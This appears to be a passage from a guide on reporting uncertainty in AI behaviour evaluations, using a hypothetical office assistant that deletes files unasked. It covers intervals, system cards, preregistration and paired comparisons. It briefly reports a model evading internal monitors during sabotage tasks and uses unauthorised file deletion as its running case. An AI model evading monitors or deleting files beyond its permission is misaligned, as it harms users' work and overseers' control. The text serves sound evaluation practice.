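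One proposal would split a report into three records. The first covers behaviour, and the second covers provenance, such as exact model versions and which figures are estimates. The third covers who ran the test, what access they had and whether they had conflicts of interest. The half-page report is weak on the third. Readers should know if the company that built the assistant also tested it.

The most recent official advice is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, written on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends repeated trials, error bars and, where the purpose is to assess risk, worst-case statistics. But it excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents. The file-deletion test falls into both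 categories. NIST's draft also concentrates on capabilities, though NIST expects many of the practices to carry over. Evaluators of behaviour therefore have to adapt advice written for capability tests.

One piece of that advice would do harm if copied directly. The Network suggests adjusting prompts until a model performs at its best, which makes sense for finding out what a model can do. An evaluator who adjusted the company's system prompt until the deletions stopped, and then tested that version, would be forecasting the behaviour of a product nobody has released. (If the company adopts the new prompt, the forecast is fine, provided that the final test uses fresh requests.)

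### What developers' system cards report

System card summaries often describe behaviour in words. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports that the model showed "a greater tendency than GPT-5.5" to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. Its GPT-6 Astra card reports that the model can "sometimes evade our internal monitors" when asked to perform certain sabotage tasks. "A greater tendency" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 30%, and giving both rates would add only a few words to the summary.

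Readers need the counts behind a ratio to judge its precision. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra produced roughly half as many high-severity misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. The precision of that ratio depends mostly on the number of flags, not the number of tasks. If Astra had 10 flags and Sol had 20 on equal numbers of independent tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.23 to 1.07, which includes 1, or no difference between the models. With 1,000 and 2,000 flags, it would run from 0.46 to 0.54.

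Anthropic assessed the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low", a judgement based on many kinds of evidence. No single behaviour rate corresponds to that phrase, and attaching a percentage to it could falsely suggest that the risk had been measured. A developer could instead list the results that would have changed the assessment.

Developers publish some error bars. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* quotes Anthropic's label for recent benchmark results, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and objects that readers can't tell whether the bars show a standard error or a confidence interval. Taken literally, the label describes a method that resamples the answers to each problem and keeps the problems fixed. For the file assistant, that would give the narrowest interval in the table, 3.8 to 4.2%. This interval is legitimate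 for the exact problems in the test, but many readers will think it applies to similar problems in general.

Academic papers are often worse at reporting uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The best example of a developer reporting calibration is still the comparison that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made between predicted and actual rates.

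### Wording a claim so that people understand it

Even a percentage can confuse people if it doesn't come with a reference class, the set of cases it refers to. In a survey published in 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. The standard meaning is that it rains on three out of ten days with conditions like tomorrow's. New York was the only city where a majority chose this answer. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time, followed by rain over 30% of the area.

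"A 4% chance of deleting files" has the same flaw. An employee might think the assistant will delete 4% of their files, or that 4% of employees will lose a file. A clearer version would be: "Out of 1,000 requests like these from office staff, we expect the assistant to delete a file without asking in about 40. The long-run average is probably between 30 and 50 per 1,000."

Readers can misinterpret a probability that is given only in words. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave people sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses phrases such as "very likely" for defined ranges of probability. People's interpretations often differed from the official definitions, even when the definitions were available. Putting the numbers next to the words brought the interpretations closer to the definitions.

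Evidence also suggests that probabilities lead to better decisions. In experiments by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012), people played a road maintenance manager deciding each night whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty for ice. Those who saw the uncertainty in the temperature forecast made better decisions overall than those who saw only a single temperature, and trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt didn't improve decisions on its own, but combining it with probabilities gave the best results.

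Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with evaluation reports, so applying these findings to them relies on analogy. But the salting task resembles a company's decision about whether to add a confirmation step, and the result suggests giving managers both a recommendation and the numbers behind it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that insurers and other non-specialists also rely on evaluation results and may not understand confidence intervals. Two plain sentences like those above, placed before the table, would help them more than the table alone.

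### Decisions that need a yes or no

An interval can be used to approve or reject a release, but someone has to choose the rule before seeing the result. Had the company's limit been 4.5%, the file assistant would have passed if the rule used the estimate of 4%, and failed if it used the upper end of the interval. Using the upper end counts a poor test against the product, which gives the developer a reason to test more. Using the lower end would reward small, vague tests, because a wide enough interval always includes an acceptable rate.

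A company can also derive the limit from costs. If a precaution costs $C$ per request and prevents a loss of $L$, it is worthwhile when the probability of the loss exceeds

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a confirmation takes 10 seconds of an employee's time and restoring a file takes 30 minutes. The confirmation is then worthwhile if the rate is above 10/1,800, or about 0.6%. Requests that don't name the files have a rate of 16%, so the confirmation is clearly worthwhile for them. For the other requests, the plausible range is 0 to 2%, so it's still unclear whether the confirmation is worthwhile. The company could keep it for now and test more of these requests.

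Reports with many numbers risk false precision. The evaluator shouldn't print 4.00% when the interval is a point wide on each side, or publish 200 separate forecasts, one for each request, as if each were reliable. A risky request's 16% comes from only ten wordings and has a standard error of nearly 11 points. Ulurmak and Kurban's table of ten models gives combined safety scores to three decimal places, although 13 of the 70 underlying figures are estimates. They warn readers against using it as a ranking, but rounding the scores to one decimal place would have conveyed the same caution.

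A developer could choose gentle rewordings to make its own model look steady, or strange ones to make a rival's look erratic. Preregistration makes this harder because the evaluator writes down the kinds of rewording, the groups of requests and the scoring rule before running the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice and recommends trying out prompts on items that are not in the final test. The evaluator should also report how many rewordings were discarded and why. Publishing every prompt lets outsiders check the selection, but developers may then train future models on the prompts, so it may be better to publish a random sample and show the rest to an independent auditor.

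### Comparing two models on the same wordings

Suppose a new version of the assistant deletes files in 3% of runs, down from 4%. If the evaluator compares the two averages as if they came from separate tests, the improvement is 1 percentage point with a 95% interval of −0.3 to 2.3, so the new version might be no better.

But both versions faced the same requests, and most of the uncertainty in each average comes from which requests happened to be in the test. If the sample contained unusually many risky requests, both rates would be too high, and the error would largely cancel in the difference. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference $d_i$ for each question and using the variation in those differences:

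$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R(R-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{R}(d_i-\bar{d})^2}$$

For the file assistant, $d_i$ is the old version's deletion rate on request $i$ minus the new version's, averaged over all wordings and repeats. Suppose the new version's rate is 10 points lower on 30 of the risky requests, 10 points higher on 10 and the same on the other 10. Neither version deletes anything on the 150 safe requests. The average difference is still 1 point, but the standard error falls from 0.68 to 0.31 and the interval becomes 0.4 to 1.6. The same runs now provide fairly strong evidence of an improvement.

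A fair comparison uses the same requests, wordings, number of repeats and scoring rule for both models. The system prompts can differ if the products' prompts do, but then the evaluation compares the two products and not the models alone. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference matters, and report how many requests had better results and how many had worse. Here, it is worth checking the 10 requests with worse results before the company replaces the old version, because the employees who make them will lose more files than before.

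### A version for a small budget

The full test takes 10,000 runs, and few organisations will run it for every behaviour they care about. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritise. For estimating a behaviour rate, the variances in the file-deletion example suggest adding requests and wordings before adding repeats.

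A reasonable minimum is to run 200 requests once in each of two wordings, then repeat 100 of those runs exactly. That makes 500 runs, a twentieth of the full test. With the same variances, the 95% interval would be about 2 to 6%, which is too wide to show whether the rate is under a 5% limit but narrow enough to rule out a rate of 10%.

The second wording and the repeats give a rough idea of whether wording matters. In the example, the two wordings would lead to different outcomes on about 15 of the 200 requests, while only one or two of the 100 exact repeats would change. These numbers are too small to establish how large the effect is, but they would justify paying to test more wordings.

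With far fewer requests, the usual interval becomes unreliable as well as wide. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the standard method estimates uncertainty poorly on tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if none of 50 requests leads to a deletion, the method gives a standard error of 0, as if the rate were certain to be 0. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6%.

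The short report needs the behaviour, the population, the system and its settings, the numbers of requests, wordings and repeats, the rate with its interval, and the two disagreement counts. The evaluator can write "not measured" for the horizon and "not checked" for calibration.
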